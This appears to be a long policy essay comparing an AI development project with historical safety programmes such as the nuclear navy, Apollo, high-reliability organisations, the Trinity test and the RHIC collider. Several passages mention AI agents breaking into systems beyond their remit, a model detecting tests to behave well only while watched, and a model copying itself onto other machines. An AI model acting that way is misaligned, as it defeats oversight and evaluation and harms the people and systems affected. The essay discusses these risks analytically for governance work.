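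Sullivan's testimony also covers the mid-1980s, when audits and several component failures raised doubts about the quality of the work, and a senior group reviewed the whole scheme. The group found that past success had made staff complacent and that some had begun to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. Something very like the normalization of deviance had started in the Navy's programme at about the same time as at NASA. The Navy caught it before another submarine sank, partly because it had just given its safety auditors an independent office. The loss of *Challenger* during this period added urgency. Even good safety cultures seem to weaken over time, so an AI project that starts with one would still need people whose job is to look for signs of decline.

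### Apollo after the fire

Apollo appeals to people who want both speed and safety. On 27 January 1967 a fire killed three astronauts in their capsule during a rehearsal on the launch pad. The cabin contained pure oxygen at high pressure and a lot of flammable material, and the inner hatch opened inwards, so the crew could not get out. NASA flew no crews for more than twenty months. Engineers designed a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, removed much of the flammable material and added nitrogen to the cabin air on the pad. Apollo 11 still reached the Moon in July 1969, within President Kennedy's deadline.

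*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* (2026), an essay also titled *Moonshot Safety*, offers this as a model for AI labs. Among other things, it criticises Anthropic for using its model Claude Opus 4.6, when short of time, to debug the software that would evaluate it. The essay proposes that no model should help build its own tests without independent review, that outside evaluators should get at least sixty working days, and that an independent body should be able to stop a lab from moving to the next level of capability.

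The history behind these proposals is partly wrong, though the proposals may still be good. The essay says of Apollo's test sequence that "No step was skipped", but NASA skipped several. Its rocket engineers, under Wernher von Braun, had planned to test the Saturn V one stage at a time, with dummy stages on top. In 1963 George Mueller, the head of crewed spaceflight, decided to fly all three live stages on the first launch, because a longer series of tests would have missed the deadline. This "all-up" test succeeded in November 1967. NASA put a crew on the third Saturn V even though the second, launched in April 1968, had shaken violently, lost two engines early and failed to restart its third stage.

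That flight was Apollo 8, which NASA had planned as a test of the lunar module in Earth orbit. By August 1968 the module was late, and American intelligence suggested that the Soviet Union might soon send people around the Moon. Managers decided to send Apollo 8 to the Moon without a lunar module if Apollo 7 went well, and they dropped a planned test in high Earth orbit. The crew therefore flew without the spare engine and oxygen supply that saved the crew of Apollo 13 sixteen months later.

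Schedule pressure changed Apollo's tests, but NASA had good technical reasons to think the changes were acceptable. Engineers had fired the rocket's stages on the ground. They traced the rocket's shaking to a resonance between its engines, propellant lines and structure, and tested a fix before astronauts flew on it. The Soviet Union also flew its Moon rocket all-up, but never fired the complete first stage on the ground, and all four launches failed. An AI project that wanted to skip a step would need to know what the step was for and how else to get the same information.

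No cosmonaut flew for eighteen months after Vladimir Komarov died on Soyuz 1 in April 1967, though the essay also claims that the Soviets did not pause. The claim that Apollo had independent verification built into its structure is even weaker. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's reliability and quality office had disappeared from the organisation charts by 1963, leaving contractors and project offices to run their own safety work in a "loose federation". Congress required separate safety offices only after the Apollo 1 fire, and those offices still depended on the programmes they oversaw for funding.

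Apollo brought home all eleven crews it flew, but eleven flights are too few to show that it was safer than the Shuttle. At the Shuttle's rate of one loss in about 68 flights, eleven safe flights in a row would happen about 85 per cent of the time. NASA's response to the Apollo 1 fire is better evidence, because it shows that a public programme in a race can stop, redesign its equipment and still win, though NASA stopped only after three astronauts had died. In a collection of essays from NASA (2006), Vaughan argues that Apollo's technical culture did not last, because tight budgets and deadlines had turned it into a "culture of production" by the time of *Challenger*.

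### The conditions for high reliability

In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at Berkeley began to study organisations that run hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that Karl Weick soon joined them. The researchers called these high-reliability organisations and watched people at work on aircraft carriers, in air traffic control and in electricity supply.

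Researchers found that even the most junior sailor on an aircraft carrier's deck could halt flight operations without asking a superior. Weick tells of a seaman who reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine might have sucked it in. The ship diverted its aircraft to land bases while the crew searched, and the next day the seaman received a formal commendation. Weick and colleagues later listed five habits that such organisations share: they dwell on failure, resist simple explanations, watch operations closely, prepare to recover from surprises and let the people who know most decide.

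The researchers found these habits under rather special conditions, which an AI project would only partly meet. One condition is that people understand the technology well. Controllers and carrier crews know in detail how their systems behave and what a fault looks like. Rickover's engineers had less experience to draw on at first, but they could rely on nuclear physics. AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting what a model will do, so an AI project would not meet this condition today.

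Another condition is generous funding. Carriers pay for overlapping checks and constant drills that look wasteful when nothing goes wrong, and the *Columbia* investigators found SUBSAFE relatively immune to budget pressure. An AI project would probably have plenty of money, since the coalition Forethought sketches would fund far larger training runs than anyone else's. But safety work needs resources that managers cannot take back when the schedule slips. In AI these are mostly computing power and time, which a project in a race would also most want to use for the next model.

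High reliability also requires people inside and outside the organisation to treat serious failure as intolerable. According to the NASA collection, La Porte stresses the role of outside "watchers", such as congressional committees and investigating boards. Secrecy need not rule out such oversight, because a congressional committee oversaw the nuclear navy from its early years. So far, people have tolerated AI failures more readily. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 led to inquiries, apologies and new safeguards, but the labs went on releasing models. A state project might face even less scrutiny if its government thought a rival was close behind.

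*High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, an early attempt to apply this research to AI, raises the problem of feedback. Crews on aircraft carriers and in control rooms do roughly the same thing every day, and their mistakes tend to show up quickly. This is less true of research, so the comparison probably works better for the routine parts of an AI project, such as guarding its models against theft or monitoring its agents, than for training a new kind of model. The essay also cites a hospital programme that reported reducing serious safety events to zero over nine years. The writer doubts the figure, but even if it is right, nine years is a long time for a project trying to build AGI before anyone else.

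Rewarding people who report errors is the condition a new project could most easily choose to meet. It requires few resources and depends mainly on how managers respond the first few times somebody brings them bad news.

In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Leveson, Dulac and colleagues doubt that habits explain as much of the safety as the Berkeley researchers thought. Air traffic control is safe partly because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft well apart, which leaves time to correct a mistake. The Berkeley researchers also observed the carriers in peacetime, when crews could delay or divert aircraft. If this is right, an AI project could copy the habits and still be dangerous if it had no time to spare. That favours plans like Brundage's, which rely on a lead over rivals, and counts against the race that the U.S.-China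 commission recommended.

### Sagan's near misses

The political scientist Scott Sagan gave the best-known reply to high-reliability theory in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a long series of near misses in the records of the American nuclear arsenal, a case that should have favoured the theory. The arsenal had huge budgets, military discipline and leaders who agreed that an accidental war would be intolerable, and no such war had happened.

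During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. The wrong alarm rang at Volk Field in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons, believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them. A few days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida, because someone was running a test tape when a satellite came over the horizon.

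Some precautions created new dangers. In January 1968 a B-52 carrying nuclear bombs crashed near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. It had been circling there partly so that its crew could confirm whether an attack had destroyed the base. If the bomber had hit the radar, or if one of its bombs had exploded, commanders might have mistaken the accident for the start of a war.

Sagan also found that the military learned poorly from these incidents. Officers had reasons to hide mistakes from their superiors, secrecy stopped units from sharing lessons, and official reviews could present a near miss as proof that the safeguards worked. In a state AI project, military control may supply the money and discipline that high reliability requires but discourage the open reporting it also requires.

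Leveson and colleagues point out that no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, and that one can read Sagan's near misses as evidence of either luck or a robust system. How each incident ended helps to decide between these readings. When a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961, a switch that engineers had installed to prevent an accidental explosion kept one of its bombs from detonating after other safeguards had failed, which is some evidence of a robust system. When an incident ended safely because an officer happened to reach a runway in time, that is mostly evidence of luck.

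### What an AI project could copy

Hastings-Woodhouse turns many of these practices into rules. She proposes a civilian-led board of technical experts with legal powers from Congress. It would vote before training began, after the first stage of training, before staff could use the new model inside the project and before the model gained wider access to data or systems. Each approval would need a supermajority. She wants the board to do more than advise because earlier experts often had no real power. The physicists who advised on the use of the first atomic bombs had no vote, and the Department of Energy can reject recommendations from the board that oversees safety at its weapons sites.

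Under her proposal, junior staff who wanted to halt a training run would go through one designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. They might have to justify the halt in writing within an hour, and the board would make the final decision on a long halt. A dissent panel modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's would have to resolve each dispute. Staff could appeal, and they could stay anonymous by having someone else speak for them.

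NASA's experience shows that having such a rule on paper may mean little. Its managers told the *Columbia* investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem, but the investigators found that this was not true in practice. On the carriers the power was real because sailors used it and commanders praised them for doing so. Outsiders could test an AI project by counting how often junior staff halted a run and checking what happened to their careers afterwards.

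Even without knowing how dangerous a model is, an AI project can protect dissent, report incidents and give an independent body the authority to stop work. The Navy limited its submarines' depth before investigating why *Thresher* sank, because it knew that shallower water was safer. It has never established the exact cause. An AI project could likewise halt a training run or cut off a model's internet access on suspicion alone.

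Restarting a project is harder than stopping it. SUBSAFE's inspectors can certify a joint because engineers know what pressure it must bear. The Navy checks each critical part against a fixed requirement rather than calculating the probability of losing a submarine, and it can do this only because it knows what keeps a submarine afloat. NASA's changes to its test sequence and the Navy's stable reactors depended on similar knowledge, and Hastings-Woodhouse's board would need it to judge whether a model was safe enough to proceed. Since nobody can yet make a full safety case for such models, she concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. A project that seriously adopted the Navy's habits might therefore spend long periods stopped, under pressure to restart from a government that had founded it to win a race.

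## The view that AI is too different for these programmes to forecast it

Some critics consider it decisive that the Navy knows far more about submarines than anyone knows about AI models. They argue that the builders of reactors, rockets and colliders could rely on established physics, while AI developers cannot, so the older programmes' safety records are poor evidence about an AI project.

People usually present this objection as a list of differences, which makes it look stronger than it is. Any two technologies differ in countless ways, and most of the differences have no bearing on a given conclusion. Similarities can be irrelevant too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) notes that being the same colour has the same logical properties among swans as being the same length has among lines. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but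 that is no reason to expect lines of equal length to do so. The philosopher Mary Hesse therefore wanted a causal connection. The inferred feature should depend on the features the two cases share, and the cases must not be known to differ in what causes it. By her standard, critics have to name the prediction they dispute and show that AI lacks the cause behind it.

### What each difference blocks

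The most basic difference is that AI developers lack a theory. Soares (2016), in *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, imagines a world where people learned to fly before they understood calculus or celestial mechanics. They could have made aircraft safer by studying crashes, but they could not have calculated a course to the Moon. AI developers are in a similar position, so they cannot give a risk bound, an argument that the probability of a catastrophe is no higher than some figure. In a report from the Institute for Security and Technology (2020), Leveson, the safety engineer who doubted the Berkeley researchers' account of reliability, called AI "unassurable" and wanted engineers to keep it out of the systems that control nuclear weapons.

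Rapid change makes it harder to learn a system's accident rate from its operation. The Shuttle that flew in 2003 was much like the one that flew in 1986, so the earlier flights were some guide to the later ones. But an AI lab may replace its best model several times in a year.

A misaligned AI model, which pursues aims its developers did not intend, could undermine a test through deception. It may be able to tell that it is being tested, and could behave well until the test was over. A crash test is informative partly because a car cannot tell that it is in a laboratory.

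All three differences make a hazard harder to measure, but they may not weaken predictions of how people will behave. Suppose the dispute on the night before *Challenger*'s launch had been about an AI model instead of a rubber ring. The engineers would have had less theory to draw on than Thiokol's did, so they would probably have found it even harder to put a number on the danger. Frequent new models would have left them less time to collect evidence, and if the model had behaved well under test, their managers could have cited that result. The deadline, the managers' authority and the engineers' fear of being blamed for a delay would have remained, and the differences would, if anything, have made a warning easier to overrule.

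A critic could still challenge these predictions by showing that AI labs differ from NASA as organisations. Prominent AI researchers can find another job quickly, and some have resigned and gone public, so managers might listen to them. A specialist in solid-fuel boosters in 1986 had few other employers. AI systems might also take over much of the reviewing and reporting, and theories about how loyal or frightened employees behave would then apply to less of the project. These objections are stronger than the objection that there is no theory of AI, because they concern why employees stay silent and projects rush. But they need evidence, and the dismissals and ignored e-mails at OpenAI do not suggest that scarce skills reliably protect people who raise concerns.

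Even if these programmes can predict how people on an AI project will behave, that does not show whether an ignored fault will waste an afternoon's work or kill thousands of people. The difference between AI and these programmes is a serious objection to using them to forecast that harm.

### One project in many classes

The objection also raises an older problem in the philosophy of probability. John Venn noticed that every case belongs to many classes, and he gave an example. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both statistics apply to an English patient with tuberculosis, but they support opposite advice from a doctor.

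Hans Reichenbach, who named the reference class problem in the twentieth century, recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Here that would be English people with tuberculosis who had gone to Madeira, if there were enough of them, but often there are too few. Venn had already pointed out that a narrower class resembles the case more closely but contains fewer examples, and eventually none.

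An international AI lab reaches that point immediately, because its narrowest class is empty. A forecaster has to use something broader:

- **A reactor operator.** The lab would run a hazardous technology continuously under expert supervision. American naval reactors have done so for over 7,700 reactor-years without a known harmful accident, but Chernobyl's operators belong to this class too.
- **A crewed space programme.** The lab would push new machines to their limits in front of politicians with a date in mind. The Shuttle lost a crew about once in 68 flights.
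- **A collider.** The lab would be a scientific body with many member states. CERN's worst accident in operation damaged its own equipment and hurt nobody.
- **A software company.** The lab would write code, release it and correct it later. On this record some failure within months is almost certain, though most such failures are cheap.

The forecasts range from near-certain safety to near-certain failure, and they are not all in the same unit. More data about reactors or colliders would make each figure more precise but would not help a forecaster choose between them.

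Sponsors of an AI project also have an incentive to choose the comparison that makes it look safest. Venn described a similar incentive in insurance. If an insurer charged English travellers and tuberculosis patients different premiums, an English traveller with tuberculosis would sign up under the cheaper heading. The phrase "CERN for AI" brings to mind CERN's good safety record, even when the proposed institution, like the one CFG proposes, would take most of its research structure from elsewhere.

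The philosopher Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that part of the puzzle rests on a mistake, because probabilities are always conditional on something. The probability of an accident may be low given that a lab is a treaty organisation and high given that it is racing a rival. These do not contradict each other, because neither is *the* probability of an accident at that lab. Hájek concedes that a practical problem remains. A government deciding whether to fund the lab has to act on some probability, so it has to decide which facts to condition on. It could use all the relevant evidence, but Hájek observes in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* (2023) that it is unclear which evidence is relevant without already appealing to probabilities.

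Forecasters who make many predictions are better off because they can check their models against many outcomes. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, discuss a hospital that estimates the chance that each of thousands of patients will soon be readmitted. Two statistical models may look equally accurate overall but disagree about a large group of patients. The hospital can then count how many patients in that group were readmitted, find that at least one model is wrong about them, and correct it. Roth and Tolbert stress that this does not help with a prediction about a single individual.

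A single AI project is only one case, but it would produce many small events. Staff would report hundreds of faults a year, and managers would fix some quickly, postpone others and perhaps punish a few of the people who reported them. Someone who expects the lab to behave like Rickover's office would make very different predictions about those faults from someone who expects it to behave like a software company in a hurry. A year of records could show whose predictions were closer. That would provide useful evidence about safety culture before any disaster, though it would not reveal how bad a disaster could be.

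For now, the best way to choose a reference class is probably the way Venn thought a doctor would. A doctor who had only those two statistics would go by the patient's lungs, since they have more to do with health than nationality does. This choice relies on knowledge of causes that the statistics do not contain. Deadlines, budgets and who has the power to stop work are the likely causes of overruled warnings, so a space agency can be a good comparison for an AI lab when predicting them. These causes hardly matter to how far a failure might spread, so predicting that requires cases where the hazard itself is similar.

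### Biology labs, computer security and drug trials

Physics programmes may be a poor guide to the safety culture of an AI project. In *AI and the A-bomb* (2024), Klyman and Piliero conclude that AI and nuclear weapons are more different than alike. They suggest also learning from fields such as biosecurity, cyberspace and pharmaceuticals. They propose that, before releasing an advanced model, companies assess its risks in secure facilities, as researchers do with lethal pathogens.

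Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens work with a hazard that can copy itself and escape unnoticed. In 2004 researchers at a virology institute in Beijing caught SARS, apparently because a procedure meant to kill the virus had failed and nobody had checked it properly. Nine people fell ill, including one researcher's mother, who died, and several weeks passed before officials recognised the outbreak. A tiny release of a virus can be as serious as a large one, whereas the energy and material on site limit the damage from a reactor or rocket, and an explosion is hard to miss. AI is partly similar to a virus, because anyone who steals a model's files can copy them indefinitely, and OpenAI took weeks to notice that its agent had broken into the Medicare portal.

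The comparison also fails in other ways. A virus does not look for a way out, and microbiologists usually know what it can infect and what kills it, so they can specify gloves, filters and air pressure for each level of containment. Their laboratories also try to keep everything contained, while an AI lab normally builds a model to give millions of people access to it. The field also lacks a dependable accident rate, because no worldwide register records every infection and near miss.

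Computer security has an adversary who adapts. If two valves each fail once in a thousand uses and their failures are independent, an engineer can multiply the rates to estimate how often both will fail together, but an attacker looks for a way to make both fail at once. A weakness may do no harm for years and then cause thousands of break-ins in the week after someone finds it, so a record without incidents is weak evidence of safety. No physics project had to worry that its own equipment was searching for gaps in the safeguards, but OpenAI's agents did almost exactly that when they reached Hugging Face.

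However, people often dispute whether a model is an adversary. The online explainer *Why is AI alignment a hard problem?* compares making AI pursue its developers' intended aims to designing secure codes, but adds that the system is not an intelligent adversary if everything goes right. Security specialists normally face an opponent outside the system, while an AI lab might be training its opponent and making it more capable. Security specialists also expect some attacks to succeed and rely on repairing the damage, which would be a poor plan for a catastrophe. The few security measures that Leveson considers highly successful are very basic, such as disconnecting a critical system from other networks. An AI project could do this during training, but few people would pay for a model that stayed disconnected.

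Drug developers have the most experience of approving things they cannot fully explain. A chemist may know a molecule's structure and still be unable to predict what it will do in a human body. Companies therefore test a drug on a few dozen volunteers, then on hundreds and often thousands of patients, and must show the regulator that it works and is acceptably safe. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. Drug development is probably closer to AI development than reactor engineering is, and it shows that a hazard can be strictly regulated before it is fully understood.

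A test can miss serious dangers if it does not resemble use closely enough. In a 2006 drug trial in London, six volunteers received an antibody at a five-hundredth of the dose that had been safe in monkeys, and all six suffered organ failure, though they survived. AI developers have a further problem, because a model, unlike a drug, may detect that it is being tested and behave better as a result. Drug trials also work because harm to one patient rarely spreads to others. Many ordinary harms from AI, such as bad medical advice, may be similarly contained, and staged trials seem well suited to those. But the harm would not stay contained if a model copied itself onto other machines during the first stage.

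These fields change the forecast of the hazard a good deal but hardly change the forecast of how people will behave. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and for more than a decade the authorities blamed tainted meat. In 2004 David Graham, a safety researcher at the US Food and Drug Administration, told the Senate that his superiors had pressed him to soften his findings on the painkiller Vioxx. People in very different fields have had reasons to suppress bad news. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists agreement between several analogies as a common reason to trust a conclusion more. The agreement here makes the choice of reference class less important, though it does not show how often suppression happens.

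### Critics of the nuclear comparison

Much of the published argument over historical analogies for AI is about who will be able to obtain the technology rather than safety culture. In June 2025, Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations and Lauren Kahn of CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, made a well-known case against the nuclear comparison in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. They argue that AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas the most important political use of nuclear technology is the bomb. A state can restrict access to enriched uranium and plutonium, but AI has no equivalent ingredient. Chips come closest, but smugglers have moved large numbers of advanced ones to China. Even one crude bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

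Horowitz and Kahn conclude that an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency would be a distraction. They would rather learn from bodies that set standards for widely available technologies, such as the Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. Their argument about controlling the spread of AI is persuasive, but they do not apply it to safety culture, and none of the three differences they identify between AI and nuclear technology gives managers a reason to listen to engineers.

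Horowitz and Kahn's points do have indirect implications for schedule pressure. If, as they say, export controls delay competitors but do not stop them from catching up, a leading project will have less room to slow down. But if the value of AI rises gradually, coming second is less damaging than it would be in a race for the bomb, so a leading project has less reason to take risks to finish first. They allow that superintelligence could give its creator a lasting advantage, though they consider the idea unproven. Governments that believe in such an advantage will feel pressure to finish first whether or not the advantage exists.

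Some critics also describe nuclear history as tidier than it was. Klyman and Piliero say that hard lines separate peaceful from military nuclear work, with no equivalent in AI. Röhrlich, a historian of the atomic energy agency, doubts in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that those lines came from the technology itself. She points out that most proliferation crises were disputes about where the line lay, and that governments settled it through long political and technical negotiation. The founders of the nuclear order found the future of their technology as uncertain as policymakers now find AI's. Some of the apparent gap between the fields therefore comes from comparing AI today with a nuclear industry that had decades to develop its rules. Röhrlich thinks that history offers lessons but no blueprints, and she does not conclude that the old institutions will suit AI.

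### What Hatz's reply rescues

Hatz (2025) gives the broadest defence of the comparison in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, which reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She accepts most of the differences that critics list: AI is software, it changes quickly, its workings are opaque, private firms dominate it, and experts disagree about its dangers. But she replies that researchers use nuclear history for several purposes that do not require the two technologies to be closely alike.

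Nuclear history can supply concepts for thinking about AI. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapted mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which states deter one another from seizing dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage the attempt. Nuclear history can also make bold proposals harder to dismiss as naive. In 1946 the United States proposed in the Baruch Plan that an international authority should control all dangerous nuclear activities, and governments seriously discussed it, which lends credibility to a similar proposal for AI chips. The plan's failure also provides a warning. One study in the review attributes the Soviet Union's rejection of it to a belief that it would cement American dominance, so a treaty that locks in one country's lead in AI may fail for the same reason.

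The review is good evidence of how researchers use the comparison, but it cannot show that the comparison leads to accurate forecasts. Hatz selected works that draw on nuclear history for insights about AI and make recommendations, so most of their writers thought the comparison worthwhile. She did not check their lessons against later events, and for most of the lessons it is too early to do so. According to Hatz, some of these researchers also acknowledge that nuclear weapons are a single case and that nobody can rerun history to see what another policy would have done.

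Concepts and bold options do not need to predict anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates analogies that make a conclusion more probable from those that only show an idea deserves investigation. A concept such as mutual assured AI malfunction belongs with the second kind. A strategist can use it to decide what to look for, even if AI rivals turn out to behave quite differently from nuclear ones. Hatz is right that differences matter little when analogies are used to suggest concepts and bold options.

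Warnings are harder to separate from prediction. A warning that a treaty will fail is a prediction about governments, and it is only as good as the causal claim behind it. Hatz says that differences can be instructive too, since we learn something if a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. But learning this depends on knowing why the policy worked and whether AI lacks the same cause. Hesse's demand for a causal connection therefore applies to warnings as much as to any other forecast.

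Some warnings from these programmes withstand this objection fairly well. Hatz describes the philosopher Toby Ord's study of how Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security. Ord infers that even an AI project as well guarded as Los Alamos would lose its key ideas at a similar rate. Rivals would stay close behind, and a project that had put off its safety research until the end would have very little time for it. Ord's inference doesn't depend on how a model works. It depends on scientists who talk, spies who recruit them and rivals who can use what they learn, and an AI project would have all of these. If Ord is right, plans like Brundage's, which rely on a long lead to make time for safety, may provide much less time than intended.

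Hatz's reply gives no such support to forecasts of the hazard. Several of the works she reviews recommend that AI developers follow the nuclear industry in showing that risks stay below a preset threshold. The industry's history is a good argument for requiring developers to show this, but it gives no reason to expect that they will be able to.

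## Calculating the chance of catastrophe in advance: the first atomic test and the colliders

A regulator can ask for a risk to stay below a threshold only if someone can estimate it. Before the first atomic test in 1945, and before two particle colliders started up in 2000 and 2008, physicists had to show that an untried experiment would not destroy the world. They had no accidents to count, so they argued from the laws of physics and from what had already happened in nature. Some people who want AI developers to calculate the risk of catastrophe in advance take the atomic test as their model.

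### Could the atmosphere burn?

In 1942 a handful of physicists met at Berkeley to work out how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion would release more heat, which might make the neighbouring air fuse too, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* prints a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division at the Los Alamos laboratory. Bethe recalled that J. Robert Oppenheimer took the worry to his superior, Arthur Compton, while Bethe did the calculations and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". At Los Alamos, Teller then gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, who studied it in much more detail.

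The test, code-named Trinity, took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in August 1946. Konopinski and Teller had apparently written a report in 1943, so the 1946 version may differ from what the physicists relied on at the time of the test. Bethe insisted, though, that they had settled the question beforehand.

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" compares, at each temperature, how fast very hot air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy. The same reasoning applies to an ordinary fire, which spreads only if burning material heats its surroundings faster than the heat escapes.

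Nitrogen nuclei are positively charged and repel one another, so they fuse only if they collide at enormous speed. Nobody had measured how often such collisions would lead to fusion. The three physicists assumed that practically every collision with enough energy would, and that each fusion would release as much energy as the most productive reaction they thought at all common. Air hot enough for fusion also loses energy. Its electrons have come loose from their nuclei, and they take energy from the nuclei and give it off as radiation whenever a nucleus deflects them. Air is transparent to this radiation, so it escapes without heating anything nearby.

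Even on these assumptions, the air would lose energy faster than it gained it. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces the physicists' summary, in which they conclude that the losses "always overcompensate the gains". The margin was huge at lower temperatures but shrank as the air got hotter. The physicists found it disquieting that at around 100 billion degrees the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains.

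No bomb could have heated enough air to that point. The hot region would have needed a radius of about 57 metres, because in a smaller one the particles from each fusion would escape before heating the air. Heating that much air would have taken all the energy in more than a thousand tonnes of fission fuel, and the Trinity bomb held about six kilograms of plutonium. In a fireball that large, hot electrons would also have lost energy to the light passing through it, widening the margin further.

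The physicists did not need to know the true fusion rate, because their conclusion held even for a rate they considered implausibly high. This is probably the most useful thing about their method. They could make pessimistic assumptions because they knew, for every quantity in the calculation, whether a higher or lower value was more dangerous. Later measurements suggest that the real fusion rate was less than half of what they assumed.

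"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" (1946) could not exclude the "distant" possibility that the atmosphere might burn in a less simple way than the one it analysed. It also warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide disaster through shock and radioactive contamination. It called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Teller had told the physicist Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, in July, than it would be with later, larger bombs, because they had been extrapolating further from known facts.

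### The origin of "three in a million"

People who retell this story often cite a number. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in *American Weekly*. She reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) points out that the 1946 report contains no such figure and no results from which anyone could derive one. The report compares the energy a reaction gains with the energy it loses, which does not involve a probability. If losses always exceed gains, the reaction dies out. In 1976 Bethe said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. When Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, asked him about the figure through a colleague in 2000, Bethe suggested instead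 that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and said that it was far too large.

Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, since Compton never corrected the article. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* adds that he lived for three years after it appeared and was still lecturing in the month before he died. But Bethe told Horgan that Compton had seen neither Bethe's calculations nor Konopinski's. If Bethe was right, the best-known risk estimate of the Manhattan Project came from an administrator who had not read the analysis. The estimate has also changed in retelling, and Horgan gives it as one in three million, a ninth of Buck's figure.

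Compton seems to have thought that a risk of about three in a million was barely worth taking in a war against Nazi Germany. AI Impacts multiplies that risk by the world's population in 1945 and gets about 7,000 expected deaths. Only a small circle of scientists and officials knew of the danger, so nobody else could say whether the risk was acceptable.

### Strangelets and the survival of the Moon

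Brookhaven National Laboratory built the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) to smash gold nuclei together. In July 1999 *Scientific American* printed a reader's letter about black holes at Brookhaven, with a reply by the physicist Frank Wilczek. He dismissed black holes but mentioned another hypothetical danger, strangelets, which he called "not plausible". *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) describes the rush of press enquiries that followed. Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to report on the disaster scenarios, and they finished by the end of September.

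The nuclei of ordinary atoms are made of two kinds of quark, up and down. A strangelet would also contain a third kind, the strange quark, and some theorists have speculated that such matter could be more stable than ordinary matter. A stable strangelet with a negative charge would attract the positively charged nuclei around it, absorb them and grow. It might eventually turn the Earth into a ball about 100 metres in radius. A strangelet with a positive charge would gather electrons around it, as a nucleus does, and do no harm.

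In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the revised version of the panel's report, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues list four conditions that must all hold for this to happen. Strange matter must be stable in bulk, very small lumps of it (strangelets) must last long enough to be dangerous, their most stable form must be negatively charged, and a collision must produce one. Experts thought each of these unlikely. High-energy collisions are a poor way to make a strangelet because the heat tends to break up anything so fragile.

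The panel also made an argument that relied less on theory. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some are heavy nuclei. The Moon has no atmosphere to shield it, so over five billion years iron nuclei in cosmic rays have hit iron nuclei in its soil about 10²⁸ times, at energies that earlier accelerators had reached. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions over its planned ten years. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets at any appreciable rate, the Moon would no longer exist.

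The comparison is imperfect because a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, so whatever the collision produces keeps moving at high speed and would probably break up in the lunar soil. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, and the products can end up almost at rest. To allow for this, the panel cut the Moon's 10²⁸ collisions by a factor of a million, to 10²². The Moon's survival then suggests that the chance of a single collision making a lasting strangelet is less than about 1 in 10²². Multiplying by RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions gives an upper bound on the risk of 2 in 100 billion for the whole experiment.

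Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, tried to close the gap by looking at cosmic rays that collide with one another in space. Some of these meet nearly head-on, as the beams in RHIC do, so any strangelets they produced would move slowly. Gas containing these strangelets would eventually form stars, which the strangelets would destroy in explosions resembling supernovae. Because astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, Dar and colleagues calculated that the chance of catastrophe was at most 2 in 100 million over ten years.

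| Natural collisions | Bound on the risk from ten years of RHIC | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, on the Moon, below RHIC's energy | 2 in 100 billion | Jaffe and colleagues |
| Very heavy nuclei on iron, on the Moon, below RHIC's energy | 2 in a million | Jaffe and colleagues |
| Iron on iron, on the Moon, at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 | Jaffe and colleagues |
| Very heavy nuclei on iron, on the Moon, at RHIC's energy | No useful bound | Jaffe and colleagues |
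| Very heavy nuclei on one another, in space, at RHIC's energy | 2 in 100 million | Dar and colleagues |

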